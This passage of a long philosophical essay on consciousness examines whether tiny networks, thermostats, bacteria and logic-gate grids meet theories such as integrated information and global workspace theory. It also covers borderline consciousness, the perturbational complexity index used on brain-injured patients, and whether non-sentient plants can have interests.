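In Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory, perception takes place in a continuing loop of sensing and acting. It becomes conscious when attention and planning use it, as when a driver who has been steering automatically notices a road sign because she has to choose a route. Herzog and colleagues also use the thermostat here, as a standard example of a device that senses and acts. Two neurons can represent it, one to detect the temperature and one to switch the heater. The thermostat lacks attention, but in some models attention is just an extra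 input from a second group of neurons, which could also be very small.

### Why more neurons do not help

Herzog and colleagues argue that having billions of neurons, as a brain does, rather than a handful, as these networks do, doesn't by itself make a system more likely to be conscious. They imagine a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours on the left and right, and see no reason to think it more likely to be conscious than a row of three. The same goes for the chain of a million copying units. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, add that if millions of neurons all do the same thing, the network behaves like a single neuron.

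Requiring a system to perform a difficult task does not rule out simple machines. A pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people, presumably without experiencing anything. A network's behaviour also depends heavily on how its neurons are connected. Three neurons, each described by one equation, can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically. Herzog and colleagues agree that this kind of complexity is important, but want a theory to specify which connections are sufficient for experience and why.

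### A workspace with four neurons

Doerig and colleagues extended the argument to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others applied to the brain. On this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and compete for access to a central workspace. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and is broadcast widely. For example, someone who sees a friend's face can then greet him, remember the meeting and walk toward him.

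Their small version has two peripheral neurons connected to a hub of neurons that excite one another. Suppose the hub has two neurons, and one peripheral neuron responds to light and the other to sound. The stronger signal takes over the hub, mutual excitation sustains it, and the hub sends it back to both peripheral neurons. This network of four neurons has competition, a workspace and broadcasting.

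Workspace theorists do not usually accept that such a network is conscious. Dehaene and colleagues said in 1998 that even their own simple model was not a complete description of a conscious workspace. But Dehaene thinks a machine could in principle have the right architecture, so he cannot rule out the small network just because it is not a brain.

A loose definition of broadcasting may include some simple organisms too. In *E. coli*, signals from receptors for many different chemicals converge on the protein CheY, which spreads to all the cell's motors. Doerig and colleagues make a similar point about the immune system. A workspace theorist can reply that the cell uses CheY in only one way, but then has to specify how many uses are enough to count as broadcasting.

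Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person represents herself as being in that state. On this view, someone consciously sees a red light only if another process in her brain registers that she is seeing it. Doerig and colleagues point out that a two-stage computer program would be conscious if its second stage only had to represent the first. If the second stage has to be the kind of thought humans have, the theory excludes the program but no longer gives a clear answer about animals and machines.

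They find a similar trade-off in several of the 13 theories they review. When a theory describes its mechanism precisely, a small network can usually have that mechanism. A vaguer description avoids this result but cannot settle which systems other than humans are conscious.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory starts from experience rather than the brain. Tononi, who introduced the theory in 2004, lists features he thinks every experience has, such as unity, and works out what a physical system would need in order to match them. He concludes that the system as a whole must have causal power that its parts do not have separately. Phi measures how much of this power it has.

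To calculate phi, one imagines dividing the system into two parts and replacing the signals that run in one direction between them with random noise. One then works out how much this cut changes what the system's present state determines about its past and future. Phi is the change produced by the cut that makes the least difference, so it is zero if at least one cut makes no difference.

A simplified calculation, which considers only the next moment, shows how this works. Take two units, A and B, which are both on. In the first pair, A drives B but B does not drive A: B copies A's last state, and A stays as it is. If nothing interferes, both units will certainly be on at the next moment. If one cuts the connection from A to B, noise turns B on or off at random, and the probability that both units will be on falls from 1 to 1/2. In units of information, the loss is

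log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

A cut from B to A changes nothing, because no connection runs that way. In the second pair, each unit copies the other, so a cut in either direction loses one bit.

| Pair | Loss from cutting A to B | Loss from cutting B to A | Phi (the smaller loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B only | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Each drives the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

The full calculation also covers the past and the contribution of each unit. Tononi and his colleagues have changed the formula several times, but in the 2014 version the pair that copies in both directions still has a phi of 1. That year Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi used a similar pair as their example of a minimally conscious system. The pair consisted of a light detector and a second unit that stored the detector's last state and fed it back.

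Doerig and colleagues state that phi is always zero in a network without feedback and always above zero in a recurrent one. The chain of a million copying units therefore has a phi of zero. Connecting its last unit to its first turns it into a ring, and a cut anywhere in the ring loses at least one bit. By the simplified calculation the ring scores 1, the same as the pair, which means that integration in this sense has little to do with the number of parts.

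Calculating phi exactly is possible only for very small systems, because each additional on-off unit doubles the number of states to consider. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes the typical example as having three to six units. If each of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* were simply on or off, its nervous system would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

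### Where is the thermostat's loop?

Published descriptions differ on whether a thermostat has feedback. Herzog and colleagues call it a single control loop but model it as two neurons connected in one direction only. Both descriptions are correct, because the switch does affect the sensor, but only by heating the air in the room.

Nobody appears to have published a phi value for a thermostat, but the rule about feedback gives a partial answer. In the simplest device, the metal strip moves the contact and nothing inside the case acts back on the strip, so phi is zero. Many older thermostats also contain a small resistor that warms the strip while the heating is on, so that the heating switches off before the room gets too warm. In these models the switch affects the strip inside the device, so phi should be above zero. If the theory is right, two thermostats that control a room equally well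 could differ in whether they have any experience.

*The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch hold that an electronic device wired like a brain would be conscious, but an ordinary computer simulating the same brain would not. By the same reasoning, a digital thermostat's phi would depend on the physical connections in its chip, not on a feedback loop in its program.

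One could also treat the room as part of the system. The sensor, switch, heater and air then form a loop in which each part affects the next, so phi could be above zero for the heated room. But that alone wouldn't make the room conscious under the theory, because when systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi has experience. Some group of parts inside the heater might have a higher phi than the whole loop.

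*E. coli* has a complete loop inside the cell, because its methylation level and its receptors' activity affect each other, as the two units do in the pair that scores 1. This suggests that phi is above zero for the bacterium's control system, although a real calculation would have to include the rest of the cell. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes an open letter that criticizes the theory for a similar implication, that plants may be conscious on some interpretations of it.

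### Aaronson's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for very simple systems with an enormous phi. His 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, used expander graphs, networks so well connected that any way of dividing them into two large parts cuts many connections. In a 2019 talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, he gave the example of a flat grid of XOR gates, which could have a higher phi than a human brain. XOR gates are electronic parts that output 1 when their two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

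A large grid of logic gates can have a high phi mostly because of its geometry. Suppose a million gates form a square, with 1,000 on each side and connections between neighbours. A cut through the middle severs about 1,000 connections, while a cut through a single row of a million gates severs only one. The version of phi that Aaronson used adjusts for the size of the pieces when identifying the weakest cut, so slicing off one corner gate does not give the grid a low score. The grid's phi therefore grows roughly with the length of its side, and a large enough grid can exceed any fixed value, including that of a brain, even though it does nothing that most people would call intelligent.

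Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply titled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)". In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi accepted that such networks are conscious according to the theory. Albantakis describes a later development of the theory that helps explain the reference to a wall. It uses grid-like networks to account for the feeling that space is extended, which remains even when a person sees only a blank surface. A large grid might then have an experience something like that of empty space.

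Aaronson thought Tononi relied on intuition selectively. Tononi and his colleagues count the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a success for the theory. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not produce consciousness. The theory explains this by the cerebellum's wiring, since it is built from separate modules with few feedback connections. In another post, *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson complains that Tononi welcomed the common judgement that the cerebellum is unconscious but refused to consider the equally common judgement about the grid.

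The cerebellum and the grid are less alike than this suggests. People with severe damage to the cerebellum move clumsily but can still describe what they see and feel, so there is evidence about the cerebellum besides intuition. Nobody has comparable evidence about a grid, so Tononi can reasonably give the cerebellum more weight. The claim that a grid is conscious rests only on the theory, which would have to be correct and apply far beyond the brains in which researchers can test it.

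It is also unclear what a high phi would mean for the grid. Pautz's *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015) considers a grid with ten times the phi of a human brain, and so, according to the theory, ten times the "amount" of consciousness. Phi doesn't seem to measure how intense an experience is, as with pain, or how much detail it contains, as with a visual scene. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf argue in *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) that phi instead measures how effectively a network transfers information throughout itself. If they are right, the grid's high phi describes its connections and has no bearing on whether it feels anything.

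### Three ways to respond

Some theorists accept that small networks are conscious. Herzog and colleagues attribute this response to Lamme, who grants small networks a near-zero degree of consciousness, and supporters of integrated information theory accept it for two neurons that drive each other. Theorists who respond this way can keep their simple condition for consciousness, but they have to explain why a brain with billions of small loops seems to have only one experience. Herzog and colleagues ask whether two conscious networks of three neurons each would, if connected, merge into one consciousness, stay separate, or form several new combinations.

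According to integrated information theory, two weakly linked networks each have their own experience, because each has a higher phi than the combination. If the links become strong enough for the combination to have the higher phi, a single experience replaces the two.

A whole can have less phi than one of its parts. If we add a third unit, C, to the worked example, and C copies A but does not affect A or B, a cut from C to the pair changes nothing. The system of three therefore has a phi of zero, while the pair still has a phi of 1. Doerig and colleagues are thus wrong to object that a whole always has at least as much phi as any of its parts, so that the theory might leave the universe as the only conscious thing. They argue more convincingly that nobody can check a cut-off for consciousness in small systems, because such systems provide no evidence about what they experience.

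A second response, which Herzog and colleagues recommend, is to treat the theories' conditions as necessary but not sufficient. This fits experiments in which people stop seeing an image when something interrupts feedback in their brains. A necessary condition can also rule systems out. If experience requires recurrence, a thermostat with no internal feedback feels nothing, unless the room counts as part of the system. But meeting a necessary condition does not show that a system is conscious, and whatever else is required may explain more about consciousness than the mechanism the theory is known for.

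Albantakis describes a cautious form of this response for global workspace theory. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has distinguished it from a more ambitious form. Under the cautious form, the theory is only that a broadcasting network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans. The four-neuron workspace is then no objection, but the theory cannot help anyone decide whether a worm or a plant has experiences.

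The third response is to add a minimum size or level of complexity. Albantakis calls this unscientific when it serves only to avoid an uncomfortable result and explains nothing else. She also argues that every complete theory will have a simplest system that meets its conditions, and that the theory's supporters must accept that system as conscious, however strange this seems. Albantakis has helped to develop integrated information theory, which already accepts its simplest systems as conscious, so this standard favours her side, but it is still fair. For example, a rule that networks with fewer than a million neurons feel nothing would not explain why the millionth neuron mattered.

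Some size requirements, however, follow from how a phenomenon works. Two cars cannot form a traffic jam, because a jam is a slowdown that spreads backward through a line of vehicles, which takes more than two. A workspace theorist might similarly argue that broadcasting matters only when many different processes can combine and use the information. The minimum size would then follow from the account of what a workspace does, which would also meet Chalmers's demand for a property that complexity makes possible. Workspace theorists have not yet worked out such an account in enough detail to apply it to an arbitrary network.

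All three responses assume that people should care what a theory implies about tiny systems. Usher, Negro and colleagues, in *When philosophical nuance matters*, think this is premature and propose that researchers first test theories on humans, not on very different systems. That seems right as a way to choose between theories, but it postpones the question about bacteria and thermostats. Whichever theory does best on humans could still be extended to simpler systems in more than one way.

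### Can anyone test integrated information theory?

Integrated information theory's claims about simple systems were central to a public dispute about whether the theory is science. In 2018, a group of researchers later called the Cogitate Consortium began planning an experiment that supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed on in advance. The team used electrodes, brain scans and magnetic sensors to record brain activity in 267 volunteers while they looked at images. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that each theory made some correct and some wrong predictions.

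In September 2023, 124 researchers signed the open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Many of them explained their reasons in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They argue that nobody can test the theory's core claims, even in principle. To calculate phi for a brain, one would have to consider every component at every scale, from the quantum level to whole brain regions. The features of experience from which the theory starts also do not determine a single formula. The theory implies that a grid of logic gates can be conscious while all the gates are inactive. Klincewicz and colleagues compare this consciousness to a soul because it would have no observable effects.

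They think the *Nature* experiment tested predictions that do not depend on the core claims and that other theories could also make. They say the same of research on the complexity of brain activity in waking, sleeping and anaesthetised people. They regard that research as good science, but almost any sensible measure of complexity would be higher in waking people, whether or not phi is consciousness.

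Tononi and 21 others replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025). They say their theory accounts for experience in objective, testable terms, and they see the attack as a sign of crisis in the rival view that consciousness is a kind of computation. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examine the charge of pseudoscience and ask what the field could learn from the dispute.

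Parts of the theory can be tested, despite the claim that it has no testable core. Albantakis describes two predictions that follow from its emphasis on causal structure. One is that neurons that could fire but stay silent can contribute to experience. The other is that changing the connections between neurons can change a person's experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Theories that identify experience with broadcasting active signals give no obvious reason to expect either effect. Researchers can look for both in people without calculating phi, and a clear failure would count against the theory.

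A success would still leave room for doubt because of Doerig and colleagues' unfolding argument. For any network with feedback, engineers can in principle build one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, they could replace two units that copy each other for three steps with a series of separate pairs, each of which copies the pair before it. This would reduce phi from above zero to zero. A person who had part of her brain replaced in this way would go on describing her experiences exactly as before, even if the theory implied that they had changed or disappeared. Doerig and colleagues conclude that reports and behaviour can never confirm that feedback itself matters.

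Usher and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would also make many rival theories unscientific, since engineers could imitate a brain's behaviour with systems that those theories do not count as conscious. Albantakis adds that researchers trust the reports of healthy adults partly because they know from their own case that such reports accompany experience, and they have no such assurance about a replacement network. This is a good reason to give human evidence priority. It also means that the evidence for the theory is weaker for worms, bacteria and grids than for people, and so is the evidence for any theory that denies them experience.

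## Is there a sharp line between systems with experience and systems without it?

Suppose that people have experiences and that the first cells had none. Every person's line of ancestors runs back to those cells, and each ancestor was nearly identical to its own parent. It is hard to believe that a parent that felt nothing ever had offspring that felt something because of one small mutation. It is also hard to imagine an ancestor that was neither conscious nor unconscious. Four claims, each plausible by itself, produce the difficulty:

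1. Some systems are conscious and some are not.
2. A series of tiny physical steps leads from a system that is not conscious to one that is.
3. No single tiny step turns experience on.
4. Consciousness has no borderline cases, so every system either definitely has it or definitely lacks it.

These claims cannot all be true. If claim 4 holds, every member of the series is either conscious or not. The first is not and the last is, so somewhere a conscious member comes directly after an unconscious one. The step between them takes the series from no experience to experience, which claim 3 rules out.

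| Position | Claim it gives up | What it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is conscious (panpsychism) | 1 | Electrons have experiences |
| Nothing is conscious (eliminativism) | 1 | Experience, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist |
| Nature jumps | 2 | Experience depends on something that has no intermediate stages |
| There is a sharp line | 3 | A tiny change can make all the difference |
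| There are borderline cases | 4 | For some systems, "Does it feel anything?" has no definite answer |

Schwitzgebel (2023) points out in *Borderline consciousness* that giving up claim 1 may only postpone the problem. A panpsychist who thinks that electrons have experiences must say which combinations of particles also have them. Most would include a cat and exclude the pair consisting of the cat's left ear and the moon, but a series of tiny steps connects these cases too. Eliminativists still need a word for what is present in a waking person and absent in dreamless sleep, and they must decide where that word applies. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks that nearly everyone has to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

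### Faint experience and borderline experience

A faint experience is still definitely an experience, not a borderline case. As a musical note fades, a listener hears it more and more faintly, but she is having an experience as long as she hears it at all, just as a dim lamp is still on. In a borderline case, it would be neither definitely true nor definitely false that there was anything it was like to be her. Similarly, a man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting his hairs would not settle the matter.

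Borderline experience also differs from experience with vague content. Someone who pictures a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles is still definitely having an experience. Not knowing whether an earthworm feels anything doesn't make it a borderline case either, because there may still be a definite answer. "Snails are a little bit conscious" could mean that snails have faint experiences or that they are borderline cases, and only the second meaning conflicts with claim 4.

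### Why a borderline case seems inconceivable

Simon (2017), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. Schwitzgebel rejects this view but sees its appeal. He can imagine that a garden snail feels something or that it feels nothing, but not that it "sort of" feels something.

In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), the philosopher Michael Antony argued that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, many familiar theories of consciousness are false. These theories, both materialist and dualist, tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties. Such properties usually come in degrees, so they would leave it unsettled whether some states are conscious.

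Two years later, in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony argued that the concept is sharp. We can conceive of borderline baldness by picturing a row of men with less and less hair, but Antony thinks that consciousness has nothing that corresponds to the hair. Having a point of view cannot play that role, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Brain structure cannot either, because the concept does not specify what consciousness is made of. Materialists and dualists share the concept even though they disagree about this.

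Simon criticizes Antony's conditions and offers a different argument. He first claims that every borderline case has a description that lets a competent speaker see why it is borderline. For example, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches tall is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men, and a competent speaker who knows his height can see why.

Simon then turns to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, no purely physical description rules out that the thing described feels nothing. A man's height can show that he is borderline tall, but a description of a brain signal that reaches barely enough areas to count as broadcast could not show that the brain's owner is borderline conscious. Descriptions of experience can't show this either, since a drowsy experience is still an experience. Simon concludes that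 if his claim about descriptions is true and zombies are conceivable, consciousness has no borderline cases.

The claim about descriptions is the weaker part. It fits words such as "tall" and "orange" because people often meet in-between cases and can recognise them, but nobody learned the word "conscious" by having in-between cases pointed out. The lack of a revealing description might therefore reflect ignorance, and Schwitzgebel says much the same about both arguments. He adds that people in 1500 might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead and that life is all or nothing. They could still have talked about gold and living things, although gold is closer to being all or nothing and life is closer to being a matter of degree.

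Schwitzgebel also thinks the demand to imagine a borderline state is unfair, because we would have to imagine what it is definitely like to be in a state that is not definitely like anything. He compares this to insisting that a shade between green and blue match a sample of plain green before we accept it as borderline. These replies explain why borderline experience would seem inconceivable even if it existed, but they do not show that it exists.

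### The case against a sharp line

Schwitzgebel's positive argument is that most theories of consciousness base it on something that comes in degrees. A global workspace can share information with more or fewer processes. If consciousness depends on learning, that learning can be more or less flexible, and an animal can remember a cue for a longer or shorter time. In his post *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, he notes that a designer could make information available to some of a system's processes and not others, so that it only partly enters the workspace. None of these theories gives a reason to draw a sharp line at any particular point.

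A small drop in temperature can turn water to ice, and a defender of a sharp line might say that experience starts in a similar jump. But freezing passes through intermediate stages when viewed closely, and it changes many properties of water together. If experience started the same way, memory, attention and behaviour should change at the same moment. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions in the brain are common, but finds no sign that falling asleep, going under anaesthesia or developing before birth always involves one. Animals also differ from one another along something close to a continuum. If experience jumped while everything else changed slowly, as the defender could reply, it would have almost no effect on what an animal does.

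Alternatively, the first step might bring only a tiny amount of experience. Schwitzgebel calls this the "luminous penny" view, because someone with one penny has money, unlike someone with nothing, but can buy hardly more. It is hard to find an animal with so little experience. If a lizard has visual experience at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. As in Chalmers's series of simpler and simpler animals, the search ends with something like a thermostat, which most defenders of a sharp line wanted to leave out.

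These arguments make a sharp line look arbitrary, but something that depends on a graded property can still have an exact threshold. The speed of a ball thrown upward from an airless planet comes in degrees, yet there is an exact minimum speed at which it escapes, and physics explains why that speed matters. A theory that derived an exact threshold for experience in the same way would answer Schwitzgebel's argument. Integrated information theory does draw an exact line, between zero phi and any positive amount, but a system of two neurons can be enough to cross it.

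Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that even "bald" has an exact boundary that nobody can find. They would reject claim 3 for every vague word. Schwitzgebel suggests that they ask instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "exactly equal to 4". His arguments would then support the comparison with "green".

He does not commit to any particular borderline case, but his candidates include animals of middling complexity, fetuses, and people falling asleep or waking from an anaesthetic. He also mentions experiments in which a second image quickly follows the first. People usually see the first image if it lasts 200 milliseconds and usually miss it if it lasts 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether there was anything to see. Perhaps they either saw the image or did not and cannot tell which, but in some of these trials there may be no fact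 about whether they saw it.

### Gradualism about evolution

Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* that if experience is physical, it probably evolved gradually, as senses, nervous systems and behaviour did. He is replying partly to the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen, who argued in 2016 that having a subjective point of view is all-or-nothing, like membership of the United Nations, rather than a matter of degree, like health. Godfrey-Smith answers that a point of view can become more or less definite. He agrees that there is no single scale of consciousness, but thinks there may be many dimensions, each with its own gradations.

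Godfrey-Smith thinks that experience took shape gradually as several features accumulated, with no moment at which it switched on. His account begins with abilities found in every cell, such as sensing conditions and responding in ways that serve the organism. Nervous systems then made coordinated movement possible in larger bodies. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has four separate nerve nets with different jobs. Animals with a left and a right side also developed ways to allow for how their own movement changes what they sense. Even the worm *C. elegans* has circuits that do this. In many such animals, patterns of activity that spread across the brain also let several senses influence an action at once.

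Godfrey-Smith argues that treating experience as a matter of degree does not by itself extend it to plants and bacteria, even though they have the earliest of the features involved. He compares this to height, where noticing that it comes in degrees does not make more people tall. In *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023), he places plants in the "no" category, at least for now, rather than in the grey area, because he thinks nervous systems are part of what explains feeling. He finds it harder to classify systems that have only some of the relevant features, such as clumps of nerve cells grown in a laboratory, which can produce large-scale rhythms like those in a brain but have no senses and no body to control.

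Godfrey-Smith and Schwitzgebel picture the grey area somewhat differently. Schwitzgebel treats consciousness as a single property with a blurred edge. Godfrey-Smith thinks of it more as a cluster of features that occur together in humans but may occur separately elsewhere. He compares it to life. For a borderline case such as a virus, saying which features of life it has is more informative than insisting that it is or isn't alive.

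The comparison between life and experience has a limit. Once we know what a virus can and cannot do, there seems to be nothing left to ask about whether it is alive, but a complete list of a jellyfish's abilities still seems to leave open whether it feels anything. A gradualist can answer that people once felt the same way about life, when they believed that it required a vital force. Their mistake shows that a strong sense of a sharp line can be wrong, but it does not show that it is wrong about experience.

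The philosopher David Papineau describes another way the answer could be indefinite. In humans, a certain kind of brain state always accompanies a certain function, and it may be unsettled which of the two the word "conscious" refers to. A silicon copy of a brain would have the function without the brain state, so there might be no definite answer to whether it is conscious, even though nothing about it is halfway between two conditions. Schwitzgebel is less sure that this kind of indeterminacy exists, because he thinks "conscious" refers to one obvious property that all experiences share.

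### Tye's two kinds of consciousness

The philosopher Michael Tye once defended borderline consciousness but changed his mind in a 2021 book. He now accepts both that borderline experience is inconceivable and that brain organisation comes in degrees. To reconcile these claims, he distinguishes consciousness from what he calls consciousness*, a bare feel with no content. In his view, consciousness* has no borderline cases because every fundamental particle has it.

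According to Tye, the consciousness* of a brain's particles passes to the whole brain when the particles form representations that are ready to guide action and thought. He compares this to a play, in which elegant acts make an elegant whole only if they fit together properly. On his view, rocks and trees have no such representations, so they feel nothing as wholes. Tye therefore gives up claim 1 for consciousness*. He also gives up claim 4 for ordinary consciousness, because it can be indefinite whether an animal has the right organisation.

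In his *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel objects that the original problem returns. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a representation is ready to guide action. If consciousness* must still either pass to the whole or not, some tiny difference in organisation decides which, and the line is as arbitrary as any that Tye criticises. But if it can be indefinite whether consciousness* passes to the whole, it can also be indefinite whether the whole animal has experience, and Tye has accepted the borderline cases that he found inconceivable. Schwitzgebel adds that his own view avoids the difficulty without attributing a new basic property to all matter.

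### A number for human brains

Doctors sometimes need a yes-or-no answer about a patient who cannot respond. The nearest thing to a measured threshold is the perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues published in 2013. They based it on an idea from integrated information theory, that a conscious brain is both unified and able to enter many different states, but the index is much easier to calculate than phi. The procedure has four steps:

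1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse through the skull and excites a small area of the cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads during the next fraction of a second, and a computer estimates where in the cortex it occurs.
3. The computer fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where the activity clearly exceeds the level before the pulse, and 0 elsewhere.
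4. A compression algorithm, like those that shrink computer files, counts the distinct patterns in the table.

The researchers then correct for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s:

index = (c × log₂L) ÷ (L × H)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries, and H measures how evenly the entries divide between 0 and 1, with a maximum of 1 for an equal split. In a table of 1,024 entries, half of them 1s, 60 patterns would give a score of 60 × 10 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.59, and 20 patterns would give about 0.20. Real tables are much larger. A score near 1 means the table is almost as hard to compress as a random one.

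The score is low if the response stays close to the coil, because most of the table is then empty. It is also low if the whole cortex responds in the same way, because the rows repeat one another. A high score requires activity that spreads widely and differs from place to place. In the 2013 study, healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake, and between 0.12 and 0.31 in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics midazolam, propofol and xenon.

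In 2016 Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and colleagues set the cut-off using 150 people who could report their experience, either at the time or after waking. Those who woke from sleep or anaesthesia and reported nothing counted as unconscious. Those who reported dreams, including dreams under ketamine, counted as conscious even though they had been unresponsive. The team took each person's highest score from several stimulations and chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups, 0.31, which classified all 150 people correctly.

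The team then tested 81 patients with severe brain injuries who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show slight signs of awareness such as following an object with their eyes, 36 scored above the cut-off. Nine of the 43 in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, also scored above it. These nine may have had experiences they could not express, or the index may have been wrong about them. The benchmark has a similar weakness, because someone who reports nothing on waking may have forgotten a dream.

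In 2019 Renzo Comolatti, Casali and colleagues introduced a faster version of the method and tested it on recordings from 108 healthy people and 108 patients with brain injuries. It also works with electrodes placed inside the brain. Its scores use a different scale, so even in humans the figure of 0.31 applies only to the original version. In 2021 Alessandro Arena and colleagues used the faster version on rats, with electrical instead of magnetic pulses. The brain's responses were complex in waking rats and much simpler under the anaesthetics propofol and sevoflurane.

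The index's cut-off of 0.31 does not show where experience begins. Among the healthy people in the 2013 study, no one scored between 0.31 and 0.44, so any cut-off in that gap would have sorted them equally well. Six minimally conscious patients in the same study scored between 0.32 and 0.49, some of them in that gap. They could have been people who definitely had experiences or borderline cases, and the index cannot distinguish the two. A cut-off can be medically useful whether the line in nature is sharp or blurred.

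### Why the cut-off does not apply to a plant or a circuit

The cut-off of 0.31 depends on human data, much like the 38-degree threshold for fever, which doesn't apply to chickens because their healthy temperature is about 41. The cut-off also depends on the strength of the pulse, the electrodes and the statistical test that separates 1s from 0s. A plant has no cortex to stimulate. A researcher could shock a leaf and record the electrical response elsewhere, but would have to choose new equipment and settings, and different choices would produce different scores.

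Recalibrating the index for plants would require some plants known to be conscious and others known not to be. Casarotto and colleagues could sort their volunteers because the volunteers told them what they had experienced. Albantakis notes the same limit for other brain-based signs of experience in healthy adults. Rats cannot report anything either, but they have a cortex like ours and react to the same anaesthetics, so a drop in complexity probably means something similar in rats and humans. A drop in a plant under ether would show that its signals had become simpler, as researchers would expect when ether blocks them.

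A circuit could also score high for reasons that have nothing to do with experience. In a chip that encrypts data, changing a single input can alter about half of the outputs in a pattern that hardly compresses. If engineers treated the input change as the pulse and recorded which outputs differed from moment to moment, the chip could score close to 1, well above the score of any waking person in the 2013 study.

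## Can something matter morally without being conscious?

No brain-based measure can yet show whether a plant feels anything. Many environmental ethicists think a plant could matter for its own sake even if it felt nothing, so in their view we can judge its moral status without knowing whether it feels. One way to test this view is to suppose that trees have no experiences.

### Why interests might require sentience

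The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things before it can have interests. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it would suffer, but a stone has no interests because nothing done to it could affect its welfare.

According to *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (Holm, 2012), Singer holds that when people say watering is in a tree's interest, they mean only that the tree needs water to live and grow normally. A car needs oil to run properly in the same sense, but nobody concludes that cars have interests.

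The American philosopher Joel Feinberg reached a similar conclusion in 1974. He thought interests require some awareness. He wrote that plants may need sunlight to perform their functions, but "their functions are assigned by human interests, not their own".

This works better for roses than for weeds, because no human interest gives a dandelion in a lawn its function. Yet people buy weedkiller because it is bad for weeds. The American philosopher John Basl (2014) uses this example in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, though he grants that the way people talk is only a starting point. Singer could say that weedkiller destroys dandelions without being bad *for* them, just as acid dissolves limestone without harming it.

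### Having an interest and taking an interest

Biocentrism is the view that every living thing matters morally for its own sake, whether or not it is sentient. Kenneth Goodpaster defended it in a 1978 article and Paul Taylor in a 1986 book, *Respect for Nature*. On their view, pouring acid on a maple's roots harms the maple even if the maple cannot care about it and no one else does.

The reply depends on Tom Regan's 1976 distinction between having an interest in something and taking an interest in it. In Holm's example, Jane reads that vitamin C is good for her and decides to buy some. If brain damage left her unable to understand what vitamins are, she would still have an interest in getting vitamin C.

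The example shows that a person can have an interest in something she cannot think about, but not that something without any experience can have interests. Singer can say that the vitamin is good for Jane because she would feel ill without it. The maple would not suffer without water, so suffering can't explain why water is good for it.

Goodpaster also argued that sentience serves something more important, the organism's life, and so is not what ultimately makes a being count. He inferred this from its function: pain and pleasure probably evolved because they help animals avoid threats and find what they need. But the reason a capacity evolved need not be what makes it valuable. Parents' love for their children probably evolved because it helped genes to spread, but few people conclude that spreading genes matters more than love.

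Goodpaster also separated whether a being counts from how much it counts. Holm imagines someone who wants to build a garden shed that would shade a cherry tree. A biocentrist thinks the tree's need for sunlight is a reason not to build there. It may be a weak reason, and the builder may still be right to go ahead.

### The argument from function

Since limestone also dissolves in acid, biocentrists have to explain what makes acid bad for the maple. Goodpaster pointed to the tendency of plants to maintain and heal themselves, and Taylor described each organism as a goal-directed "centre of life". Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, treats these as forms of a single argument. The version she examines most closely is Basl's, which he developed partly with Ronald Sandler. In outline, it has four steps:

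1. An organism's parts have functions, because they exist as a result of what similar parts did for its ancestors. Maples have roots because absorbing water helped earlier trees to survive and reproduce.
2. Something whose parts exist for such reasons has ends. Roots are supposed to absorb water, and roots that cannot do so are defective.
3. Whatever promotes a thing's ends is good for it, and whatever frustrates them is bad for it.
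4. So the maple has a good of its own, and acid is bad for it because it stops the roots from doing what they are there to do.

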